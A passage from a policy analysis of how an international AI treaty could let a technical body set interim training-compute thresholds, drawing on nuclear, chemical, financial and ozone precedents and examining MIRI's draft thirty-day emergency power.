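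Critics have wanted the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium lowered for decades. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the US Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is enough for a bomb. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that modern designs need even less. The IAEA's defenders reply that the figure describes a state's first bomb and includes material wasted in making it. The 2022 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary still uses 8 kg.

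Lowering the significant quantity for plutonium would force the IAEA to admit that it was further from its goal at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Halving the significant quantity from 8 kg to 4 kg would raise that to twenty, with no change in the accuracy of the measurements.

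Experts can therefore fail to update a number as easily as governments can. They organise their work around it, and any change makes their past performance look worse. Keeping an old number does limited damage for plutonium, because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. But even if the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and a technical body with the IAEA's habits would be keeping an obsolete threshold.

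### Twelve years without a limit

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies must declare certain listed chemicals, but many ordinary products contain traces of them. The Convention therefore exempts mixtures with a low concentration and leaves it to the conference to approve guidelines on what counts as low. It gives no interim figure to use until the conference approves them.

The Convention entered into force in April 1997. In May 2000 the conference agreed on a concentration limit of 30% for the less dangerous listed chemicals. It did not agree on limits for a small group in Schedule 2, part A, until December 2009. One of these is PFIB, a very poisonous gas that forms as a by-product of making non-stick plastics. The 2009 guidelines exempt mixtures containing up to 1% of these chemicals, or up to 10% if the yearly amount is small enough.

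For more than twelve years, each government chose its own limit. The United States used 30% in its regulations, while other states applied stricter limits. A factory in one country could have to declare a mixture and accept inspectors, while a competitor elsewhere could handle the same mixture without doing either. Any provisional figure would presumably have served the conference better, but states with loose limits had little reason to agree on one quickly.

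A compute treaty could face the same problem with its counting rules. If the parties could not agree on how to count 16-bit operations or the computation that went into a teacher model, each government would count in its own way, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would mean something different in each country. An interim counting rule would at least apply the same method in every country.

### The 10^26 default in the United States

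President Biden set the only provisional compute thresholds so far, in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models and computing clusters, and told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Training the biology model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, ten times the second threshold, while no publicly known model had reached the first.

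The default allowed the reporting duty to apply before officials acted. The Commerce Department did not propose a detailed reporting rule until September 2024. The proposal kept the 10^26 figure for general models, but the department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, just under fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

Here, too, the provisional number was on its way to becoming permanent. The experts had almost a year to choose a different figure but proposed the one they had inherited. After the order ended, California's 2025 law on frontier AI used the same figure, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

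Trump revoked the whole order as part of a change of policy, so nobody had to decide whether 10^26 was the right threshold. The revocation therefore shows more about how easily an executive order can be undone than about the number itself. A treaty would be harder to abandon in a day, but an interim value would still depend on the treaty's political support, even if the technical case for it were strong.

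### Who decides, and what lasts

| Rule | Who sets the provisional value | How long it lasts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-selling threshold | ESMA's board of national regulators | Three months, renewable by ESMA | Lapsed after a year, then became permanent in the EU; Britain later reversed it |
| EU-UK catch limits | ICES advice, with exceptions for special stocks | Until the two sides agree | Usually no need for it |
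| Seabed rules | Council of 36 states | Until the Assembly approves or the Council amends | Assembly approved the exploration rules within days |
| Drugs, 1961 convention | Commission of 53 states | Until the final decision | Little or no use |
| Drugs, 1971 convention | Each state for itself | As each state decides | No binding provisional control |
| US 10^26 reporting line | The president | Until officials define conditions | Officials proposed the same figure; next president revoked the order |
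| Nuclear significant quantity | IAEA, on expert advice | No limit | Unchanged since the 1970s |
| Chemical concentration limits | Nobody | No interim value | States used different limits, for some chemicals until after 2009 |

Governments kept the decision in most of these cases. An expert body set a binding provisional number alone only for short selling, where the number triggered a confidential report. ICES can supply one for fish, but the two sides exempted the stocks whose limits would be hardest to accept. The IAEA's figure is an inspection goal, not a prohibition. Where the provisional measure is a prohibition, as with narcotics or ICAO's ban on battery cargo, the treaty gives the decision to a group of states. A technical body with the power to lower the threshold for a ban on training runs would have more authority than any expert body in the table.

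Provisional values also tended to last once they were in use. The EU made ESMA's threshold permanent, and Congress kept the controls on fentanyl. The Seabed Authority's Assembly approved what its Council had adopted, and ICAO's Assembly confirmed its Council's carbon baseline. Britain confirmed the short-selling threshold but reversed it three years later. No political body in these cases rejected a provisional value at its first opportunity.

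These cases cannot be used to estimate how often provisional measures become permanent, because they were chosen for their resemblance to an interim threshold rather than at random. There are also few of them, and a provisional measure that governments quietly dropped after a month would be much harder to find. Some of the measures in these cases would probably have become permanent no matter who had proposed them.

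The reasons that provisional numbers and controls persist may apply only partly to compute. ESMA's number lasted because reporting firms had already paid to adapt, so keeping it cost them little. A company that had cancelled a training run would keep losing money while the ban remained, and would have a strong reason to fight it at the next conference. But a government that wanted to raise the threshold again would have to defend allowing training runs that the treaty's own experts had called dangerous, which may be even harder than voting to relax controls on fentanyl.

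## What a clause granting the power would say

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI would let the head of its technical body lower the limit on training runs without first asking any government, and the new limit would bind for thirty days. None of the expert bodies described so far can tighten a ban on its own judgment. The MIRI clause and a similar one in an earlier draft seem to be the only published wording for an interim compute threshold. Both are short and leave out most of the difficult choices.

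### MIRI's thirty-day power

The November 2025 draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The drafters thought governments could stop people from heavily modifying these models, but not from using them. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before they started.

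The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. Both must agree to a Council decision, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years and can recall them.

Normally the Director-General only "proposes" changes to technical definitions. Article III(4)(d) makes an exception where "inaction poses a security risk". The Director-General may then immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse. If the Director-General lowered the ban threshold from 10^24 to 5×10^23 FLOP on 1 March and one government had not agreed by 31 March, the threshold would return to 10^24.

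No later version seems to have changed the clause. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, still describes emergency updates that last up to thirty days. The July 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues leaves out the treaty text and refers readers to the full paper.

### What the thirty-day clause leaves open

The draft has no rule against issuing the same order again on day 31. Even if a strict reader objected that a repeat order evades the need for approval, the Director-General could lower the limit to 4.9×10^23 instead of 5×10^23 and call it a new change.

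How much this matters depends on when the veto applies, which is also unclear. If either government can veto an order on its first day, repeat orders are harmless, but the emergency power lasts only until one government objects. If governments have to wait until day 30, an order stays in force for the full thirty days, and a determined Director-General could extend it month by month. The drafters' notes suggest an early veto, since they describe rapid decisions as ones that "must survive being vetoed", but the treaty text suggests a late one, since it says urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days".

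The power to recall the Director-General is a weak safeguard, because a recall is presumably a Council decision and so needs both governments to agree. If an order hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, China could block the recall.

The clause refers to "changes", so the Director-General may be able to raise the limit as well as lower it. The condition about security risk makes this unlikely, but a Director-General might argue, for example, that defenders urgently needed a larger model to find software flaws before attackers did. The clause also doesn't restrict the size of a change, so the Director-General could cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^20 for thirty days, which would stop most work on language models.

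Articles III and IV are also hard to reconcile. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, but under Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds by the process in Article III. Suppose the body wants a routine cut from 10^24 to 8×10^23. If it can only propose, the cut needs both governments' agreement. If it can modify the threshold subject to a veto, the cut binds unless one of them objects. Article XIV, on revisions, supports the second reading, because it lets the body change definitions subject to the Council's veto. But then the emergency power would be weaker than the ordinary one, since an urgent cut would lapse after thirty days of silence and a routine cut would not. The thirty-day limit makes more sense if routine cuts need approval. Negotiators would have to state explicitly which rule applies, because the result differs whenever a government fails to answer.

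### Who could change the number in other drafts

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same thresholds and thirty-day power as MIRI's later draft, but its Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. Members try to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could confirm an expert's number indefinitely over the objections of both the United States and China. Under the later draft, either of those two governments could end the interim number.

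The annotations acknowledge that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and that experts may not trust governments with technical questions. As an alternative, they suggest a different procedure for each definition, depending on how much it matters and how quickly technology could overtake it. Under this approach, negotiators could give experts more freedom over the rules for counting operations than over the ban itself.

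Miotti's 2023 draft would give experts the widest power with the fewest conditions. The future agency would adjust both thresholds without a trigger, size limit, expiry date or confirmation by governments. It could lift the ban entirely if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti clearly expected the thresholds to fall, but the agency could also raise them.

A different approach gives the experts power over projects. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty with a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, presents the treaty as a way to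 pause AI once the institutes make that judgment.

The threshold in such a treaty matters less, because it only determines which projects the institutes examine. But somebody still has to update it, since an efficient model trained below the threshold would presumably escape the audits. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found that views on the timing of updates differ widely. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revisions as often as "every couple of months", which a conference that meets once a year could not manage.

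### A two-sentence clause

Negotiators might start with two sentences: "Where delay would pose a security risk, the technical body may change the threshold by a factor of at most three. The change binds at once and lasts 180 days."

In the earlier invented case, a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, its conference meets in mid-November, and in February the technical body learns of a training method about three times as efficient. Under the clause, the body lowers the threshold by the full factor of three, to 3.3×10^24, on 1 March. That day a company is training a model on a thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The run has used 6×10^24 FLOP in ten weeks, and the company had planned to stop at 9×10^24 after five more weeks.

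The clause limits how large the change can be and how long it can last, which looks reasonable. But the company cannot tell from it whether to switch off its chips, and most of the clause's other terms have similar gaps.

### Trigger

"Security risk" is a broad condition for using the power. Almost any large training run poses some security risk to somebody, so a government that disliked an order would struggle to show that the body had misused its power.

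A list of events would be tighter. It could include a finding that a new method halves the computation needed for a given capability, or the theft of a leading model. But the list would miss events its drafters did not foresee. Negotiators writing in early 2024 would probably not have listed reasoning models, which OpenAI first released that September.

Tying the trigger to the threshold's purpose would probably work better. The body could act if it found that a run below the threshold could reach the capability the parties wanted the threshold to prevent. This would cover any cause, including unforeseen ones. The parties would first have to write down which capability 10^25 FLOP stood for, perhaps as scores on a set of tests. They would also need to set a minimum size for the change, because estimates from public benchmarks are often wrong by a factor of two.

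The draft by Scher and colleagues includes another tool that might make some emergency orders unnecessary. It allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only the techniques on a list that the technical body keeps. If a developer invented a more efficient method, the body could leave it off the list instead of lowering the threshold. Unlike a lower threshold, this would not affect companies that used older methods. But inspectors would have to tell a new technique from a small adjustment to an old one, and developers could still use the method in runs below 10^22 FLOP.

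### Evidence

The body could try to show that a model of a certain size would be dangerous, or only that developers can now reach a known capability with less computation. Danger is much harder to prove. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and that small changes to a test's prompts can change the results a lot. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

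The clause should require the body to prove only the gain in efficiency, because the body could almost never prove danger in time to act on a new method. In the example, it would show that models trained with the new method on about 3×10^24 FLOP match older models trained on 10^25. The parties already made the political judgment that this level of capability is too dangerous when they chose 10^25.

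The body would have some of the data it needs. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers must hand over their training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the body can test the finished models to see whether the thresholds need revision. But if the body based its order on a gain found in small experiments, the gain might not hold at full size, and the order would then be mistaken.

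The clause could require stronger evidence for a longer order. The body could issue a thirty-day order on reasonable grounds, such as one credible report and a small experiment of its own. To extend the order to 180 days, it would need to repeat the result on a larger scale. If the result didn't hold up, a few companies would have lost a month of training, which they could probably bear.

Miotti and Akash Wasil have argued that developers should have to provide evidence of safety instead. Scholefield and colleagues note that the two accept this is not fully possible in practice. But the requirement could work for a narrower question, since a company could show from its code that its run did not use the new method.

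Publishing the evidence is risky, because outsiders might learn the method from a finding detailed enough to convince them. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may share summaries of its tests but normally keeps the details secret. An order could follow the same rule, giving the council the full evidence and everyone else a short statement of reasons. Companies would then have to obey a limit without being able to check the evidence for it.

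### Permitted range

A limit of "at most three times" needs a starting point. If each order counts from the threshold in force, rather than from the last number the parties adopted, the effects of successive orders compound. The table assumes that the body issues a new order whenever the old one expires, and that the November conference reaches no decision.

| Order | Starts | Each order counts from the current threshold | All orders count from the parties' number |
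|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | – | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| First | 1 March | 3.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Second | 28 August | 1.1×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Third | 24 February | 3.7×10^23 | 3.3×10^24 |

Three orders of 3× each lower the threshold by a factor of 27 in under a year. After six, it would be about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, not far above the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring. Because the two-sentence clause sets no minimum time between orders, the body could issue all six in a week. A cap on the total reduction would prevent this and add only a few words to the clause, such as "no lower than one third of the value last adopted by the conference".

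A cap of threefold on changes would be enough for 180 days of gradual progress at any rate up to about ninefold a year, but not for a sudden tenfold gain like the early one from reasoning models. After the largest permitted cut, the threshold would still be more than three times too high, and the body could do nothing more until governments acted. A treaty could allow a larger cut for a shorter time, such as tenfold for thirty days. The shorter period seems a fair exchange for the larger cut, because the states most affected could not ignore such an order and would have to meet quickly.

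The range also needs a floor, and a sensible one is the smallest run that inspectors can detect. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent unmonitored. Running at full speed, such a cluster could perform 3.7×10^23 operations in about nine months, so a ban at that level would apply to some unmonitored runs. This may be why the draft also lets the Director-General reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters.

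In a treaty with several thresholds, changing one can make it inconsistent with the others. Under the MIRI draft, if the Director-General lowered the 10^24 ban threshold more than tenfold, new training would face a stricter limit than further training of older models. Lowering it more than a hundredfold would put it below the level at which developers must report their runs. The simplest rule would be for each order to change all the thresholds by the same factor, with a separate floor for the reporting threshold.

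### Direction

Wrongly lowering the threshold is easier to correct than wrongly raising it. If the body wrongly lowers it from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24, a company loses some months and can then continue. If the body wrongly raises it to 3×10^25, a company may finish a model that still exists after the order expires, and someone may have copied it. For a ban, the clause should therefore let the body lower the threshold in the interim but not raise it.

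The body must be able to withdraw its orders. If the finding behind an order proved wrong after three weeks, the body should be free to restore the 10^25 threshold the same day, but not to go above it. A ban on "any increase" would accidentally prevent this and keep a mistaken order in force until it expired.

Some people will need runs above the threshold for good reasons, such as medical research. MIRI's draft lets the technical body permit specific activities above the ban, subject to the Council's veto, while *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a two-thirds vote of the Council. Either method is safer than raising the threshold for everyone. But every company would ask for an exemption, and the body granting exemptions would have a good deal of power over individual companies.

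The argument for allowing only reductions is weaker when the threshold only triggers reports. If training budgets grow and hundreds of ordinary models exceed the threshold, raising it for 180 days mostly saves paperwork. The clause could let the technical body raise or lower a reporting threshold, but only lower one that triggers a ban.

### Voting inside the body

If a Director-General decides alone, as in both texts with a thirty-day power, an order can follow the evidence within hours. If a committee decides, the clause needs a voting rule. A consensus rule lets one member block any order. A simple majority is quick, but an order that passed by eleven votes to nine would be hard to defend to governments. A two-thirds majority, or fourteen votes, is a reasonable compromise for a committee of twenty.

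The committee could copy the time limit in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which the Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. But the clause should require votes to be counted against the full membership, not copy the draft's rule of a two-thirds quorum and a majority of those present. Under that rule, eight of the twenty experts could lower the threshold for the whole world if six were absent.

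Ending an order should also take fewer votes than issuing one. If both needed fourteen votes, seven members could keep an order in force after the other thirteen had decided it was a mistake. The committee could avoid this by requiring fourteen votes every thirty days to keep an order in force.

A mixed procedure would use the strengths of both bodies. The Director-General could sign an order lasting thirty days, and the committee would have to confirm it by two-thirds for it to last 180 days. The procedure would fail if committee members, to avoid causing embarrassment, confirmed whatever the Director-General had signed. Making the committee vote on the threshold value itself, instead of voting yes or no, might help.

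### Duration

The example's 180-day term is too short for an annual conference. An order that starts on 1 March ends on 28 August, eleven weeks before the delegates meet. If the need for an order is equally likely at any time of year, about half of all 180-day orders will expire before the conference can vote on them.

Thirty days can work in MIRI's proposal because two governments can meet whenever they like, but it would not work for an annual conference of all member states. The drafters could make an order last until thirty days after the next conference closes, but an order issued just after one conference would last almost thirteen months. It would be better to let an executive council confirm the order within the 180 days and extend it until the next conference, so that governments have a say soon after the order takes effect.

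The length of an order also affects whether a state has reason to leave the treaty. Miotti's draft lets a state withdraw with six months' notice, and the MIRI draft requires twelve. If an order lasted thirteen months, a government that strongly opposed it could leave the treaty before the order ended. A 180-day order gives that government little reason to leave, because even Miotti's notice period is about as long.

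### Renewal

Even if the total change were capped at a factor of three, the body could keep the threshold at 3.3×10^24 FLOP forever by renewing the same order, without any government having approved it. ESMA's renewals of its short-selling threshold did little harm, because the threshold only triggered reports. When a threshold triggers a ban, probably only the council or conference should be able to extend the order.

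The clause has to define a renewal, or the body could avoid the rule by changing the threshold slightly. It could require new evidence for every new order, but that is easy to satisfy in AI, where there are new results every week. A time limit is harder to evade. The clause could limit interim orders to a total of 180 days in force between two conferences, regardless of how many there are or the reasons for them.

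That limit would cause trouble if a second, unrelated jump came in September, after the body had used all the days it was allowed. Governments would then have to act themselves, through the council or a special session. Such a limit still seems better than an interim power that never ends, provided the council can meet quickly.

The limits also have to cover the technical body's related powers. Under the MIRI draft, the body can pause a training run, or a whole "class of training runs", if monitoring shows worrying capabilities. The pause has no thirty-day limit and lasts until the body considers the runs safe, although either government could presumably veto it. A Director-General who could not renew a lower threshold could instead pause every run above 5×10^23 FLOP, with much the same effect on companies.

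### What happens at expiry

If the threshold simply returns to 10^25 FLOP on 28 August, the company in the example can restart its run that day and finish on 2 October. The model will then already exist when the November conference discusses whether to prevent it. Other companies that had waited out the order could do the same, and there might be more large runs then than at any other time of the year.

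If the order instead stays in force until the conference decides, this problem disappears, but a provisional number can become permanent without a vote. A minority that prefers the lower number can keep it by blocking agreement, just as a minority that prefers the old number can bring it back that way under automatic expiry. Each rule favors one side, so negotiators would have to decide whether they are more worried about wrongly keeping the lower number or wrongly returning to the old one. Some will say that a ban on dangerous training should keep the lower number, but governments with large AI companies will almost certainly refuse to join on those terms.

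A middle course would let the ban lapse but keep the affected runs under supervision. After 28 August, until the next conference closed, a company could train between 3.3×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP only with inspectors' approval. MIRI's draft already treats runs between 10^22 and 10^24 this way. The paused run could continue if the inspectors agreed, and the conference would at least know about it. Inspectors could in effect extend the ban by refusing every request, so the arrangement would need a deadline for their answers. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets a developer go ahead if the agency has not replied within thirty days, but this deadline is weak because the agency can extend it without limit.

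### Training runs already under way

The run at 6×10^24 FLOP is 1.8 times the new threshold and will reach 2.7 times that threshold if it finishes. The clause could treat it in several ways.

| Rule | What happens to the run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and delete | The company loses ten weeks of training | Nobody can undo it if the finding was wrong |
| Stop and seal | Inspectors hold the half-trained model until the order ends | A working model above the limit still exists |
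| Finish | The run reaches 9×10^24 five weeks later | The order misses the largest current runs |
| Finish without release | The company completes the model but may not use it outside a monitored site | Thieves or insiders could still take it |
| Ask permission | The body checks the run and decides | One company's project depends on the body's discretion |

A half-trained language model usually works, but is weaker than the finished one. Stopping the training run therefore does not remove the danger unless somebody also controls the copy of the model.

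MIRI's draft seems to require the company to ask permission to continue the run. A government that discovers a run above the thresholds must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. It is not clear whether this covers a run that was lawful when it started, but the wording does not exclude one. Miotti's draft has no such rule, though it would require governments to show that they can stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold.

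Asking permission looks like the best rule in this example because the order responds to a new method. If the company is using an older one, its finished model will be no more capable than the parties were willing to accept when they chose 10^25. The body can confirm this from the training code, and there would then be little reason to stop the run. But the company must not switch methods halfway. If the new method is three times as efficient, the remaining 3×10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 9×10^24 FLOP with the old method, and the whole run would be equivalent to roughly 1.5×10^25. The MIRI draft allows a developer to make only small changes during a run, and the technical body must approve them in advance.

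A second company might have planned a run of 9×10^24 FLOP and completed only 2×10^24 by 1 March. If the clause counts computation already used, the company may lawfully continue until it reaches 3.3×10^24. If it counts the planned total, the company must stop immediately. Counting computation used is fairer and requires no guess about the company's intentions, but inspectors would have to watch the run closely as it approached the limit.

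An interim value should apply only to training after the order takes effect, so that finished models are exempt. Miotti's draft bans possessing and using systems above its threshold, as well as developing them. Under that wording, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 3.3×10^24 would make it illegal to keep a copy of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which both took more computation than that to train. Anyone can download these models, so many ordinary users would be in violation as soon as the order took effect.

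### Rushing to beat an order

Companies that expect a lower threshold have a reason to finish large training runs before it takes effect. Importers in the United States similarly stocked up on goods in early 2025 before new tariffs. Nobody seems to have studied how AI developers would behave under a treaty, so any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess.

Advance notice would make it easier for companies to rush to finish training runs before the new threshold applied, and it would help the richest companies most. With fourteen days' notice, a company with ten thousand chips could start and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, while a company with a thousand chips would need about 116 days. An order that binds at once would remove this advantage, but a new research paper, a leak or an unplanned committee meeting could still alert companies that one was coming.

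The number of chips sets the speed of a run, so a company can't easily hurry one that is already using its whole cluster. It can start earlier, move chips from other work or rent more. If the clause let every run under way finish, a company might start several runs early, with poor data and little preparation, so that they were under way when the order came. It might also cut its safety testing to release the model sooner. Requiring companies to ask permission to finish a run gives them less reason to rush, since starting early wouldn't guarantee that they could finish.

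A total cap would also help, because companies would know that no interim order could cover a run below 3.3×10^24 FLOP before the next conference. Without a cap, a series of orders could eventually cover a run of any size, so companies would have a reason to hurry all their projects. With one, some companies would presumably choose runs just under 3.3×10^24 FLOP to avoid the risk, which the body might welcome.

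The developer of a new method is the hardest case. It knows about the gain before the body does, and reporting it may lead the body to stop the developer's own run. The treaty could require a report within days and penalize missed reports, but the body might never learn of an unreported method. The treaty could also let a developer that reports promptly finish its current run, though that might be the most dangerous run in the world at the time.

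### The interim number as a starting point

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Diplomats with instructions from their governments are less suggestible than the people in that experiment, but few will have an independent view on whether a threshold should be 3×10^24 or 6×10^24.

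Bargaining could produce the same effect even if psychology played no part. Suppose delegates at the November conference settle halfway, in powers of ten, between the parties' old number and the interim one. After one threefold order, they would agree on about 5.8×10^24 FLOP. If the body could issue three such orders, they would agree on about 1.9×10^24, three times lower, without having heard a better argument. A Director-General who expected this would have a reason to ask for the largest cut the clause allowed.

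The expiry rule matters more than the psychology because it determines which number applies if the delegates fail to agree. Supporters of the lower interim number have to win votes if the old number would return, and opponents have to win them if the interim number would stay. Automatic expiry therefore weakens the effect, provided the order is close to expiring when delegates vote and governments believe it will end.

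The conference could also ask the body for a range instead of a single number. The body might report that the evidence supports a threshold between 1.5×10^24 and 6×10^24 FLOP, explain what each end of the range would permit, and leave the choice to governments. The clause could also require the body to publish, alongside the interim value, its best estimate of how wrong that value might be. Delegates may still choose the interim value already in force, which would not always be a mistake, because it may reflect newer evidence than the old threshold.

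A threshold can also persist without any order. Miotti's and MIRI's drafts, written two years apart, both set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and Scholefield and colleagues list another proposal from 2023, by Robert Trager and others, with a threshold at the same level. The drafters may have reached it independently, since a round power of ten is an obvious choice. But if the number stayed the same in research papers through two years of rapid progress, negotiators should expect it to be at least as hard to change once it is in a treaty.

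## Whether states and courts would accept the power

Even a well-drafted clause fails if governments ignore the interim threshold or courts refuse to enforce it. Governments are more likely to obey a body they regard as legitimate, meaning they accept its right to decide even when they would have decided differently. *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky 1999) compares this to going to an arbitrator, whose ruling both sides agree to follow even if they think it wrong. Such authority might rest on democratic decisions, public participation, the consent of states or expertise. A technical body would not be elected, so its legitimacy would depend mostly on consent and expertise, which are weaker grounds for a limit on training runs than for most technical rules.

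### Consent in advance

The simplest defence of the power is that states agree to it. A government that ratifies the treaty accepts the procedure for setting thresholds, so it has consented to whatever number the procedure produces. Bodansky calls this general consent, meaning consent to a way of making rules, and contrasts it with specific consent to one particular rule. He gives the example of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. A state can accept the court's jurisdiction in advance, or it can agree to bring a single dispute.

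The history of the International Court of Justice is not encouraging, because France and the United States each withdrew their general consent to its jurisdiction when a case touched something they cared about. France did so in 1974, during a dispute over its nuclear tests. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance in 1946, but gave notice ending that acceptance in 1985, after the judges agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. Britain is now the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that still accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance.

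Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, quotes a harsher objection from the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". No state can have accepted the substance of an amendment that nobody has written yet. Helfer adds that nobody can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, so a government that dislikes a new obligation can refuse to comply. The more burdensome the obligation, the more likely it is to refuse, even if it once endorsed the procedure.

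Tomuschat's objection is strong against Miotti's draft, which would let a future agency raise or lower the thresholds by any amount. It is much weaker against a capped power. With a total cap of threefold and 180 days between conferences, a parliament knows before it votes that the worst case is a limit of 3.3×10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 for half a year, so its approval is close to specific consent.

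A parliament cannot foresee whom an interim cut to the threshold will hurt. A country with no developer above 10^24 FLOP gives up nothing when it ratifies. Four years later it may have one company halfway through a training run of 8×10^24 FLOP, and an interim cut would stop the country's only serious project. The clause and its worst case have not changed, but the government now bears a loss it did not face when it ratified.

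Food standards show how the consent behind a body's power can weaken even without a new vote. Two UN agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1962 to write food safety standards, which were only recommendations. Trade agreements in the 1990s made them a reference point for judging national rules. Bodansky explains that a national rule that matches a Codex standard counts as compatible with trade law, while a stricter rule needs extra support, particularly scientific evidence. Some commentators then began to question the commission's legitimacy, although its work had not changed.

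One remedy is for the technical body's power to expire every five years unless the treaty's conference votes to renew it, whereas the European Commission's five-year power over the AI Act's threshold renews automatically. The vote would require governments to decide again once they knew which companies they had. Depending on the voting rule, though, a few unhappy states might block the renewal.

### The ozone precedent

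Defenders of interim values can point out that states already live with rules they have not individually accepted, and environmental treaties are the usual example. Wiersema argues in the abstract of *The New International Law-Makers?* (2009) that conferences of the parties often reach agreements that alter a treaty's application and scope without every party's consent and without letting those who disagree opt out.

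The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes furthest. Its parties can adopt an "adjustment" that tightens the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, and none can opt out. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the industrialised and the developing countries voting.

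But according to Helfer, the parties had never used the vote and had adopted every adjustment up to the time he wrote by consensus. He draws on Jutta Brunnée's 2002 study of consent in environmental treaties, which found only a handful of other treaties that allow comparable changes without an opt-out, and those require consensus. He also cites a survey of some 400 environmental agreements by Bernhard Boockmann and Paul Thurner, which found that treaties usually keep one of two safeguards. Where a majority can adopt a change, the treaty typically also requires ratification, and where a change binds governments that stay silent, the parties usually have to adopt it by consensus.

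The ozone treaty's majority rule may work even without a vote, since a reluctant government that expects to lose one has a reason to settle. The record does not rule this out. But the ozone parties had unusually little to disagree about. Chemical companies had developed affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, so a tighter limit often created a market for the companies that sold them. An AI developer has no substitute to sell when a treaty stops its largest run. Helfer concludes that nobody has yet tested such procedures on states that are fundamentally divided.

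Nico Krisch's *The Decline of Consent* (2014) gives a reason to expect that negotiators will avoid the test. Krisch argues that the formal rule of consent has been fairly resilient, and that states in a hurry tend to bypass it through informal arrangements or rules that powerful states impose on others. American export controls on advanced chips, which since 2022 have restricted the computing power many other countries can buy, are an example of such imposed rules. An interim value would be an attempt to act with similar speed inside a treaty, with at least a promise of equal rules for everyone.

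### Expertise and the unchanged number

The other main defence is that the experts know more and will get better results. People accept a central bank's interest rate for roughly this reason, although few could check it. The argument seems to suit compute thresholds well, because the evidence is technical and much of it is secret.

Another argument for the power is that a fixed threshold weakens the ban as algorithms improve. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a threshold left unchanged for a year loosens the ban sixfold without any government having voted for it. A state that joined to keep a certain capability out of reach could fairly complain that it never consented to that either.

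This argument shows that an unchanged threshold needs a justification as much as a changed one does, but not that experts should make the change. Governments can usually call a special session, and if they know about the drift and choose not to meet, they have in effect decided to accept it.

The strongest argument against expert authority is that choosing the threshold also means deciding how much risk is acceptable and who bears the burden of reducing it, which are political questions. Suppose a committee finds that a ban at 10^25 FLOP leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic model within a year, while a ban at 3.3×10^24 leaves 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the lower threshold would stop five projects, four of them in the same country. (Both probabilities are invented, and no committee could estimate them well today.) The committee would still have no scientific way to choose, and members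 who agreed on every fact could vote differently because some were more cautious than others.

Drafters can remove much of this problem by splitting the question so that the experts measure only the gain in efficiency. The experts then act more like auditors than legislators, and their authority rests on their technical knowledge.

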